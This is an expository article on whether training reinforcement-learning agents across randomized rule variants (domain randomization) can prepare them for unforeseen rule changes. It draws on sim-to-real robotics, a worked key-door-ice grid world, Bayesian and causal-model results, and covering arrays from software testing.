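# Whether training over rule variants can anticipate open-world rule changes

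## What is training over rule variants, and which changes are new to the agent?

Training over rule variants means training an artificial agent in many versions of an environment, each with slightly different rules. Designers use it when they cannot reproduce the conditions the agent will face exactly, and they hope the agent will cope when the rules change after deployment. The method is most common among roboticists, who call it domain randomization. They vary friction, weights or lighting in a simulator and then run the trained controller on a real machine. The method has since spread to software. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to language models that call external tools, replacing sensor noise with noisy text and faulty motors with failed calls. Critics object that someone must first decide which rules to vary, and that the world changes in ways nobody listed. To judge that objection,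 we need to know when a change is new to an agent, which depends at least as much on the agent's training as on the change.

### Agents, policies and environments

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy, now usually a neural network, maps what it observes to what it does next. In reinforcement learning, the agent improves its policy by trial and error. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that brought more reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so earlier rewards count more.

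Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process is partially observable if the agent sees only part of the state, which is often the case.

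A rule is anything that determines how an environment responds to actions or what counts as success, such as the friction of a floor or the effect of a key. In an MDP, rules are mostly in the transition and reward functions. A rule set is one complete assignment of rules, and it defines one version of the environment. The generator is the program that chooses rule sets and builds the training environments from them.

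### The gap between a simulator and a robot

The method grew out of robotics, where reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a physical robot can easily provide. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used about 100 million simulated time steps to teach a robot arm to push a puck across a table. The simulation took eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. The physical arm, at roughly 25 actions a second, would have needed a month and a half of continuous operation. Engineers therefore train in simulation, but the simulator differs from the world in ways collectively called the reality gap.

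Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, varied the simulator instead of making it more accurate. They trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from a camera image, using deliberately crude simulated pictures in which the textures, lights, camera position and up to ten distracting objects changed at random from one image to the next. They hypothesized that, with enough variety in the simulator, the network might treat the real world as one more variation. Peng and colleagues then applied the idea to physics, randomizing 95 simulator parameters, including the puck's mass (0.1 to 0.4 kg), its friction (0.1 to 5) and the mass of each link of the arm (a quarter to four times the default).

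The idea is older than these papers. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. The newer methods differ mainly in changing the simulator's own parameters.

### The objective

Peng and colleagues write $\mu$ for the list of simulator parameters, which amounts to a rule set, and look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

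$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho_\mu}\big[J(\pi,\mu)\big],\quad\text{where}\quad J(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)}\big[r(s_0,a_0)+r(s_1,a_1)+\dots+r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})\big]$$

The right-hand part, $J(\pi,\mu)$, is the average return of policy $\pi$ under a single rule set $\mu$. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, the agent takes action $a_t$, and the reward is $r(s_t,a_t)$. The return is the sum of the rewards over the $T$ steps of an episode. A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states and actions in one episode, and $p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)$ is the probability of that sequence when $\pi$ acts under $\mu$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means "expected value of". The generator draws rule sets from the distribution $\rho_\mu$, and $J(\pi)$ averages $J(\pi,\mu)$ over those draws. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes $J(\pi,\mu)$ for one fixed $\mu$. In practice,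 the program approximates the averages by repeatedly drawing a rule set and running an episode, and it updates the policy from the collected episodes as it goes.

In this version, only the physics depends on the rule set $\mu$. Muratore and colleagues also let the reward depend on $\mu$, so what counts as success can vary.

Someone has to supply $\rho_\mu$. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) describe a designer who randomizes the parts of the model that seem uncertain, most commonly by drawing values uniformly from a range. In *Dropout's Dream Land*, Wellmer and Kwok (2021) describe the basic idea more broadly, as randomizing as much of the simulator as possible without fundamentally changing the task. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which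 uses essentially the same objective, notes that a wider distribution covers larger modelling errors but makes learning harder and can make the resulting policy more cautious.

### A grid world with a key, a door and ice

An invented example shows what the average does. An agent moves one cell at a time on a grid. A red, a blue and a yellow key lie near the start, and one of them works a lock on the wall. The lock opens a door some way off, with the goal just behind it.

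Two routes lead from the lock to the door. The short one takes two steps and crosses a cell of ice beside a pit. With probability $p$ the agent slides into the pit, and the episode ends with a return of 0. The other route is dry and takes six steps. The return for reaching the goal is 1 by the short route and 0.8 by the dry route, because later success is worth less. Trying keys does not reduce the return. The agent cannot see $p$, but the same ice covers a strip near the start, where sliding does no harm.

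The generator varies the colour of the working key and the slipperiness $p$. Each property it can change is called an axis of variation. The generator chooses red or blue as the working colour with equal probability, and never yellow. It draws $p$ uniformly from 0 to 0.3 when the red key works, and from 0 to 0.1 when the blue key works. Coverage is the part of all possible rule sets that the generator produces.

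A policy that always takes the short route earns $1-p$ on average, or 0.85 over the red rule sets, 0.95 over the blue ones and 0.90 overall. A policy that always takes the dry route earns 0.80 everywhere. The objective therefore favours the short route, even though it earns only 0.70 at $p=0.3$. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that under domain randomization a policy can do well on average by giving up performance under some rule sets to gain it under others. A policy given $p$ would switch to the dry route whenever $p$ exceeded 0.2 and would average about 0.91, so testing the ice can add at most about 0.01 in training.

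### Four cases of change

Suppose that training is over and the rules change. The table gives four changes to the grid world.

| Case | Rule set after the change | What training contained |
|---|---|---|
| Value inside the range (interpolation) | Red key works, $p=0.17$ | Values on both sides of 0.17, with the red key |
| Value outside the range (extrapolation) | Red key works, $p=0.6$ | Nothing above 0.3 |
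| New combination | Blue key works, $p=0.25$ | The blue key, and $p=0.25$, but never together |
| Unvaried axis | The door closes again three steps after it opens | Only doors that stayed open |

Interpolation is the mildest kind of new change. The agent may never have trained on the exact value 0.17, but a policy that handles 0.16 and 0.18 will probably handle 0.17 too.

Under extrapolation, the trained habit can become harmful. At $p=0.6$, the policy that always crosses the ice earns 0.40, half of what the dry route would earn. Slipperiness has an order, so a policy might have learned that more sliding means more danger. Colours have no order, so an agent could not have learned from red and blue keys that the yellow key might become the one that works. If that happens, an agent that has learned to leave yellow keys on the floor never opens the door. Kirk and colleagues separate ordered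 from unordered axes for this reason, and rank extrapolation along an unordered axis as the hardest type of generalization on their scale.

The new combination is less obvious. Throughout training, the ice was fairly safe whenever the blue key worked. A policy could therefore learn to take the short route whenever blue worked, ignoring the result on the practice strip, and lose nothing by it. At $p=0.25$, that policy earns 0.75, while the dry route would earn 0.80. Kirk and colleagues illustrate the same case with friction and gravity. In training, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. An environment with both at 0.5 then combines familiar values in a new way, which they call combinatorial interpolation.

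The closing door is a different kind of change. An agent that tests the ice, finds it slippery and takes the dry route now arrives at a shut door, because the route takes six steps and the door closes after three. This careful policy scored best in training, but it now fails when the ice is slippery, which is when the dry route used to be the right choice. The reckless policy gets through whenever it does not slide. Every rule set that the generator draws has a door that stays open, so one could call this extrapolation too, along an axis on which training contained a single value. But two policies that behave alike when doors stay open receive the same $J(\pi)$, so training gives no reason to prefer either, however differently they would behave when a door closes.

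Simulators leave some axes unvaried for two reasons. Sometimes the parameter exists but the designer keeps it fixed. Tobin and colleagues, for example, fixed the height of the table, while Peng and colleagues varied theirs between 0.73 and 0.77 metres. Sometimes the simulator lacks the mechanism. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists battery voltage that sags under load, worn parts and the effects of heat among the things that simulators commonly leave out, and treats these separately from parameters with wrong values. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. If a simulator has no battery model, varying its friction parameter will not add one. *World Models* (2026) notes more generally that domain randomization varies parameters within a fixed physics engine, whose structural assumptions, such as perfectly rigid bodies, may not match reality.

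The same change can thus fall under different cases for different agents. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a grid world for studying sudden rule changes. In its leading example, a yellow key opens the door until a chosen episode, when it stops working and a blue key opens the door instead. The key's colour is an unvaried axis for an agent that has only ever met the yellow key, but a swap from red to blue is routine for an agent trained with the generator above.

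### When the change comes, and what the policy does about it

When a change happens also matters. In the framework of Kirk and colleagues, the rules may differ between episodes but stay constant within each one. Peng and colleagues mostly trained this way. They drew masses and friction at the start of each episode and held them fixed, varying only the delay between actions and the sensor noise from step to step. Muratore and colleagues call randomizing once per episode the most common practice, but say it lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. The reasons for it are largely practical. Redrawing these values at every step makes learning much noisier, and if the cubes in a simulated stack keep changing size, they lose contact or overlap.

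Outside the laboratory, rules can change in the middle of an episode. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) studies environments in which the rule set holds for a random length of time and then jumps, mid-episode, to another from the same distribution. In the grid world, the agent might test the practice strip at $p=0.05$ and then meet ice at $p=0.3$ beside the pit. With the red key, both values lie inside the trained range. But training never varied whether the ice changed between the strip and the pit, so the agent relies on an outdated measurement.

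A policy can handle a change in two ways. Its usual behaviour may work regardless, as with the always-dry policy, which earns 0.80 at any slipperiness. Or it can adapt, for example by counting its slides on the strip and then picking a route. Aljalbout and colleagues make a similar distinction between systems that are agnostic to a difference and systems that adjust to it. Adapting to the ice takes memory, since nothing in the agent's view at the lock reveals $p$. Peng and colleagues gave their policy a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of past states and actions from one step to the next, so that it could infer the physics from what had happened. They preferred this to a separate module that estimates named parameters such as mass, because someone would have to decide beforehand which parameters to estimate.

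A good return does not show which of the two has happened, or whether the agent detected the change at all. Balloch and colleagues give the example of a locked door that becomes permanently unlocked. An agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching the key, reach the goal as reliably as before, and never find the shorter way. They use "novelty" only for sudden changes to an environment's mechanics or properties, and sort novelties by whether the best solution gets longer, gets shorter or stays about the same length. Only some novelties force the agent to act differently to succeed, and only those test whether it is prepared for an open world, where changes can occur that the designer did not list.

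Run-time adaptation is a change of behaviour during use in response to what the agent observes, and it need not alter the network's weights. Peng and colleagues' policy kept the same weights on the real robot, and only its memory changed. Other agents go on learning after deployment. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a re-keyed door. The new lock looks like the old one, so the agent has to try its key and fail before it has any evidence of the change. The paper's system then retrains its policy in the altered environment. Such an agent can recover from a change that its training never included, but only after failed attempts that a policy already able to handle the change would avoid.

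## Why might the designer have to list every kind of change in advance?

When the door in the grid world began to close again, the policy that had scored best in training failed on slippery ice, and more practice with the same generator would not have helped. Critics of training over rule variants generalize from cases like this. Their argument has four steps:

1. A generator varies only the properties that its code can change.
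2. Training rewards the agent only for what it does in environments that the generator produces.
3. After deployment, some rules will change in ways that the generator could not produce.
4. Training therefore gives no reason to expect the agent to succeed after such a change.

If the conclusion holds, a designer who wants the agent to survive some kind of change must think of it beforehand and write it into the generator.

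The claims about the generator and the rewards are nearly true by definition. Some generators produce new rules, but their code still limits which rules they can produce, and even a fixed list of kinds of change can yield more rule sets than training could cover. The more debatable claims are that deployment will bring unlisted changes and that training gives no reason to expect success on them.

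### The case that nobody can anticipate everything

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, treats unlisted change as unavoidable, writing that all systems in the field will end up "encountering situations where their expertise is incomplete or incorrect". The paper's example is an underwater vehicle built to work near the surface in coastal waters. When it enters a new region, unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent degrade its batteries.

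Mayank Kejriwal, who studies game-playing agents at the University of Southern California, takes a similar view. In *Reinforcing robustness of ai agents to open-world novelty*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2021) write, "We cannot anticipate, or plan for, every change in the real world." They define an open world as one that is not fully parameterized, so no list of adjustable properties describes it completely. In an article for The Conversation, Kejriwal describes changing a digital version of Monopoly so that players pay a wealth tax when they pass Go, instead of collecting $200. A person might start keeping cash in hand when approaching Go, but an agent that has learned to buy property aggressively may not find the right balance until it is too late.

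Neither author concludes that agents are helpless against unlisted changes. Langley wants agents that notice when their expectations fail, work out why and repair their own knowledge. Langley objects that reinforcement learning needs millions of runs, which an unfamiliar physical setting does not allow. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues set a higher target in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*. They want systems that get better at handling adverse events by going through them, as an immune system does.

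Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, criticize training over variants more directly. Under this strategy, which they call "anticipate-and-train", researchers collect varied problems, add whatever they can foresee, train one policy and release it into a changing world. They think the criticism also applies to meta-learning, which trains an agent across many tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones, because the researcher still has to specify the distribution of tasks. The "Knightian" in the title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with measurable probabilities from uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

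Listing every kind of change is easier if the kinds are broad. Langley sorts changes into four families: changes to space and what fills it, to objects, to processes and to constraints. SAIL-ON, a US defence research programme on novelty that ran from 2019 to 2023, used eight types. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with chess. In an example of an "events" change, captured pieces re-enter the game after a delay. A list this coarse might well be complete, but it would not be enough to build a generator. A programmer who knew only that unexpected events can happen would not know to write code that brings captured pieces back. SAIL-ON therefore kept the people who designed the agents apart from those who invented the novelties, even though the types were part of the programme's shared framework.

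### Why training cannot tell some policies apart

The step from "never rewarded" to "no reason to expect success" rests on a short derivation. Write $h_t$ for the agent's history at step $t$, meaning everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. A policy with memory chooses action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$. For simplicity, suppose that the state determines what the agent observes. The probability of a whole trajectory under rule set $\mu$ is then a product:

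$$p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)=P_\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P_\mu(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $P_\mu(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state, and $P_\mu(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the transition function. The policy enters only through the factors $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$.

Now take two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that choose actions with the same probabilities after every history that has a non-zero probability in training. Go through any trajectory step by step. While the history so far is possible in training, both policies contribute the same factor. Once the history becomes impossible, the product is already zero for both. Every trajectory therefore has the same probability under $\pi$ as under $\pi'$, for every rule set that the generator draws. The average returns are equal, and so $J(\pi)=J(\pi')$, whatever the two policies do after all other histories. (If observations are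 continuous, any single history may have probability zero. The policies then have to agree on a set of histories with total probability one.)

Suppose two policies agree on every history that any sequence of actions could produce in the generated environments. Exploration cannot distinguish them, because whatever actions the agent tries while it learns, it never reaches a history where they differ. Nothing that happens in training can therefore test those differences.

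In the grid world, suppose both policies test the ice and take the dry route when it seems slippery. They differ only when the agent finds the door shut after opening it. The returning policy walks back to the lock by the dry route, turns the key again and crosses the ice to the door in two steps. The pushing policy keeps walking into the shut door until the episode ends. In training, doors never close once opened, so both policies earn the same training return.

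The rules then change so that the door closes three steps after it opens. The red key works, $p=0.3$, and both policies have taken the dry route because of the practice strip. The pushing policy earns 0. The returning policy reaches the door 14 steps after first turning the key: six steps out, six back and two across the ice. That is 12 more steps than the short route alone, so if every four extra steps multiply the return by 0.8, as they did for the dry route, success is now worth $0.8^3\approx0.51$. The agent gets across the ice with probability 0.7, so its expected return is about 0.36. A third policy could respond to the shut door by walking back and jumping into the pit, and it would tie with the other two in training.

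Such ties also occur in practice. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with a standard algorithm repeated the same wrong guess at every step when it misjudged a new picture. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked down its list of candidates, did as well as the original in training but better on new pictures. The new pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so a tie in training can matter even when no rule has changed.

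### What can still favour the right policy

The derivation does not show which of the tied policies a learning algorithm will produce. That depends on the algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training equally well.

A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so what it learns in training also affects what it does elsewhere. Early in training, the agent in the grid world will often reach the shut door before it has turned any key, and it eventually learns to go to the lock. If the network reacts mainly to the shut door, it will also go to the lock when the door closes again, like the returning policy. But it might instead record that it has dealt with the lock and head for the goal from then on, in which case it will push against the closed door. Both networks fit the training perfectly. Earlier learning can also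 affect which behavior the network adopts, for instance if it has learned from text or video that some doors swing shut.

The old and new rules may also have much in common. When the door starts to close, the keys, the ice and the map stay the same. Clary (2023), in *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty*, argues that an agent may still be able to estimate some causal effects from what it observed before a change. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, argues that an agent's existing expertise is a strong and reliable bias for learning after the change, as long as the environment changes piecemeal. Langley adds that some researchers have taken "open-world learning" to mean a problem with no constraints at all, and calls this unrealistic.

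Holder and colleagues report that some agents in the SAIL-ON evaluations coped with a novelty without adapting, because their approach did not depend on the novelty's details. The reckless policy in the grid world also needs no new learning, since it reaches the door before the door closes.

Lehman and colleagues are unconvinced that generalization will usually handle changes the designer didn't list. Far from the training data, they write, "there is no theoretical reason to assume sensible generalization" from a neural network. They imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness. It then meets an unknown species whose features blend those of edible ones. A network that interpolates will classify it as edible, but a sensible agent would leave it alone, since a mistake could be fatal. Yet they also acknowledge that some policies withstand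 surprises better than others. For example, an aircraft with spare fuel can cope with many emergencies that nobody specified.

The conclusion of the four-step argument is therefore too strong. The training return gives no reason to expect success after an unlisted change, but the learner's bias or prior knowledge might. To rely on either, a designer needs evidence that it suits the changes the agent will meet, which is hard to get for a change nobody has thought of.

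### Acting when the environment is uncertain

A designer can train the agent to account for its own uncertainty about the environment, instead of leaving the tie to the network's bias. Ghosh and colleagues observe that an agent with limited training does not know exactly which environment it is in, even if it can see the whole state. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to use the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek in new zoos.

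To make this precise, they use Bayesian probability. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a possible environment, in the sense of a full MDP, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be what training has revealed. A prior gives each possible environment a probability before training, and the evidence turns it into a posterior, $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$. Now imagine that each episode begins by drawing an environment from the posterior without telling the agent which one. The result is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, whose hidden part is the identity of the environment. The paper calls it the epistemic POMDP. The return of a policy in it is

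$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{\text{po}}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

If the true environment is really drawn from the prior, this equals the policy's expected return at test time. The best policy generally needs memory, because what happens during an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. It may even take actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment, to hedge between them.

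In the grid world, this breaks the tie. If the posterior gives a 1% chance that doors close after three steps, then at $p=0.3$ the returning policy has an expected advantage over the pushing one of about $0.01\times0.36=0.0036$, which is small but enough to rank them. If the prior gives closing doors zero probability, no evidence can raise it, and the tie remains. Lehman and colleagues object to Bayesian methods because someone has to define the space of hypotheses first. The prior must include closing doors, though a broad one might do so without anyone having named them.

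Ghosh and colleagues also turned the idea into a practical algorithm, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each for differing from their combination. They tested it on four video games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, it clearly outperformed a standard algorithm in three games and matched it in the fourth. The new levels came from the same generators as the training levels, so the experiment supports planning for uncertainty within a known family of environments but did not test new kinds of change.

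### Could a causal model replace the list?

A designer might not need to list changes if the agent understood how its environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that sufficiently robust agents must understand this, in a precise sense.

They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network. This is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. A change to the environment is an intervention on the network. A local intervention alters one variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for instance by fixing, shifting or flipping it. A mixture applies different local interventions with chosen probabilities. For each such change $\sigma$, the agent supplies a policy $\pi_\sigma$. The policy's regret is how far its expected utility falls short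 of the best possible.

Suppose that the regret is at most $\delta$ for every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. Then, for almost all decision tasks that meet the theorem's assumptions, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's policies alone. The model's probabilities $P'$ satisfy

$$\big|P'(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\big|\le\gamma(\delta)$$

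where $v_i$ is a value of variable $i$, $\mathrm{pa}_i$ are the values of its direct causes, and $P$ is the true probability. The error bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows linearly while $\delta$ is small. With no regret at all, the policies determine the exact causal graph and probabilities of everything upstream of the utility.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. In the choice between the two routes, suppose the short route gives a reward of 1 if the ice holds and 0 if it fails, while the dry route always gives 0.8. Without interference, the ice fails with probability $f$. The agent is then told that someone will make the ice fail with probability $q$, and that otherwise nobody will interfere. The short route now has an expected reward of $(1-q)(1-f)$, so a perfect agent switches to the dry route at $q=1-0.8/(1-f)$.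 If it switches at $q\approx0.11$, we can infer from its choices that it knows $f$ is about 0.1. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition for larger networks. To control the outcome under every disturbance, the agent has to know what influences it, what influences those influences, and so on.

Richens and Everitt also prove the other direction, that an accurate causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find the best policy for any goal defined on its variables. This holds even for interventions that replace a variable's probabilities and give it new causes, provided no variable ends up causing itself. The result supports the optimist's case, because an agent that has the model and knows what has changed can work out what to do, even if it has never practised under that change.

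The result assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, which rules out most reinforcement learning, including the full grid world. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction by proving that robust agents must have learned a causal model even when their actions change the environment. The result also assumes that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn.

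More importantly, the theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that coping with an unannounced change is at least as hard, so the agent still needs a causal model. But the model alone is not enough, because the agent must also discover what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses this by combining the causal and Bayesian approaches. Its planner keeps probabilities over both the current state and the possible changes to the causal model, and chooses actions using both.

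### What training has to contain for the agent to learn the model

The theorem does not say that training over rule variants will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt say explicitly that an agent cannot learn one if its training data do not determine it. Data can fit two models equally well, and Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example. A medical system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly what each does to its patients. Then it meets patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the healthy value. Two causal models agree about everything in training, but recommend opposite treatments for the new patients:

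| Situation | Causal model | Average outcome, treatment A | Average outcome, treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Either | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Second drug | First | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second drug | Second | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Bellot and colleagues ask what an outside observer can predict about such a system. When the outcome is simply good or bad and the observer has no other information, the observer can rule out treatment $d^*$ only if some other treatment $d$ satisfies

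$$P_d(z,\text{good})+P_{d^*}(z,\text{bad})>1$$

Here $z$ is the value that the change imposes, and $P_d(z,\text{good})$ is the probability, in training under treatment $d$, of seeing $z$ together with a good outcome. The sum can exceed 1 only if $z$ occurred in more than half of the training cases under at least one treatment. Healthy blood pressure occurred in 40%, which is too few. In the grid world, a door that shuts after the agent has opened it never occurred. Extra assumptions about how the world works could narrow the possibilities, but they would have to come from outside the data.

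Another limit is that interventions, according to Richens and Everitt, do not naturally represent a change in the set of variables itself. The closing door is a fairly mild case because whether the door is open is already a variable, and the change gives it a new rule. But an agent trained in a simulator without a battery could learn the simulator's causal structure perfectly and still know nothing about batteries.

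Even then, a causal model can help with the effects of the missing variable, because mixtures of interventions can produce any distribution over the variables the model contains. If Langley's underwater vehicle models propeller thrust, it could plan around a known loss of thrust even if its model has no variable for kelp. But without that variable, it could not predict that the loss will recur wherever kelp grows.

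## Does every combination of rules have to appear in training?

Even if a designer could list every rule that might change, several rules could change together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the list. As critics point out, no generator could show an agent more than a small fraction of the combinations it may meet. How much this matters depends on how the rules interact and on whether the agent learns them as separate parts.

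### How fast rule sets multiply

Ten rules that can each be on or off give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ rule sets, which a simulator can easily run through. If each rule has five possible values, there are $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ rule sets, and each additional rule multiplies that number by five.

The number of possible rules grows even faster in cellular automata, which researchers have also used to test how learners handle unfamiliar rules. A one-dimensional automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that all update at once. Each cell's next state depends on the current pattern of cells in its neighbourhood, and the rule is a table that lists the next state for each pattern. A neighbourhood of three cells has $2^3=8$ patterns, so there are $2^8=256$ possible rules. A neighbourhood of five cells has 32 patterns, so there are $2^{32}$ rules, or about 4.3 billion.

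Yet an observer can identify any of those 4.3 billion rules from 32 observations, one for each pattern, because each observation halves the number of rules still possible. An agent that had learned to fill in the table as it watched could handle rules it had never seen. The number of rule sets is therefore a poor guide to how many an agent has to practise in.

### Covering every pair

Software testers have the same problem. A device with 20 inputs and ten settings for each has $10^{20}$ combinations of settings, and a typical budget allows a few hundred tests. Testers often settle for a covering array, which is a set of tests that includes every combination of a few settings at a time. Six tests are enough to cover every pair of settings of ten on/off rules:

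| Test | Rule 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| B | on | on | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| C | on | on | on | off | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| D | on | off | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |
| E | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
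| F | off | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | on |

Any two columns together contain all four pairs of settings. Test A has both rules off. Each rule is on in exactly three of the other five tests, so any two rules must both be on in at least one test. No two rules are on in the same three tests, so each is also on in some test where the other is off. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five, and an eleventh rule would need a seventh test. For any three of the ten rules, 13 tests are enough to cover every combination of settings.

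Covering pairs or triples helps only if failures rarely need more conditions than that. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compared records of real failures to check this. In 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. They also examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and concluded that no failure in any of these collections involved more than four to six conditions.

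However, testing only pairs can miss many bugs. On the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, pairwise tests found over 80% of some types of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute where Kuhn works, therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six settings, but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect. For the device with 20 inputs, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover all combinations of four settings, a tiny fraction of the $10^{20}$ needed to test every full combination.

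Such a test plan can still miss failures caused by values it doesn't include. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket failed under a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than that of Ariane 4. A covering array built from Ariane 4's velocities would have combined them with the other test conditions but never included the higher velocity that caused the failure. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the approach may work less well when failures depend on a sequence of events, as they often do for an agent acting over many steps.

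Covering arrays can help a designer find gaps in a generator. In the grid world, the generator produced the blue key only with fairly safe ice. If the designer had divided slipperiness into three bands and checked every pair, they would have easily seen the missing combinations. But testers use covering arrays to check an existing program, while a generator's rule sets have to train a good policy. A large network that trained only on the six rule sets in the table could memorize a separate response to each and still earn a perfect return. Its performance on the other 1,018 would depend on what it learned from those six.

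### When the parts determine the whole

Sometimes a learner needs to see very few combinations. Suppose that each rule adds its own delay to a task. With two rules set to $a$ and $b$, the total time is $f(a,b)=\varphi_1(a)+\varphi_2(b)$. If $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the normal settings, then

$$f(a,b)=f(a,b_0)+f(a_0,b)-f(a_0,b_0)$$

The right-hand side never changes both rules at once, so a learner that knows the delays add up can predict the time for any pair. For ten rules with five values each, it needs the normal rule set plus one set for each of the four alternative values of each rule, or 41 rule sets instead of 9,765,625.

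Rules often interact, though. Return to the grid world and suppose that a visible spring marks a door that closes three steps after it opens. The table gives the better route from the lock and its expected return:

| | Door stays open | Door closes after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Safe ice ($p=0$) | Short route, 1 | Short route, 1 |
| Slippery ice ($p=0.3$) | Dry route, 0.80 | Short route, 0.70 |

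If training changes one rule at a time, it includes every cell except the bottom right, where both rules change. A policy that ignores the spring and takes the dry route whenever the ice is slippery is perfect in the other three. When both rules change, it arrives at a shut door and, as before, earns about 0.36 at best. The agent responded correctly to each change in training but had no chance to learn that one changes the right response to the other.

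Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, worked out conditions under which a learner can safely fill in such missing cells. They consider data that come from a function of the form

$$f(z)=C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\dots,\varphi_K(z_K)\big)$$

Each $z_k$ describes one component, $\varphi_k$ turns that description into an intermediate result, and the composition function $C$ combines the results. In the delay example, $C$ is addition. The paper proves that a model that fits the training data perfectly will be right on new combinations if three main conditions hold. Training must include every value of every component. It must include enough variety around each value to reveal what that component contributes. The model must already have the correct $C$ built in.

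Their experiments used pictures of two simple shapes, one of which could partly hide the other. In training, one shape varied while the other stayed at or near a base setting. The researchers scored the models by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. A general-purpose network scored 0.95 on the kinds of pictures it had trained on but −0.50 across all combinations, worse than guessing the average. A network with the composition function built in scored 0.96 on the familiar kinds and 0.95 across all combinations. When the researchers left a band of positions for one shape out of training, the second network's errors were concentrated in that band.

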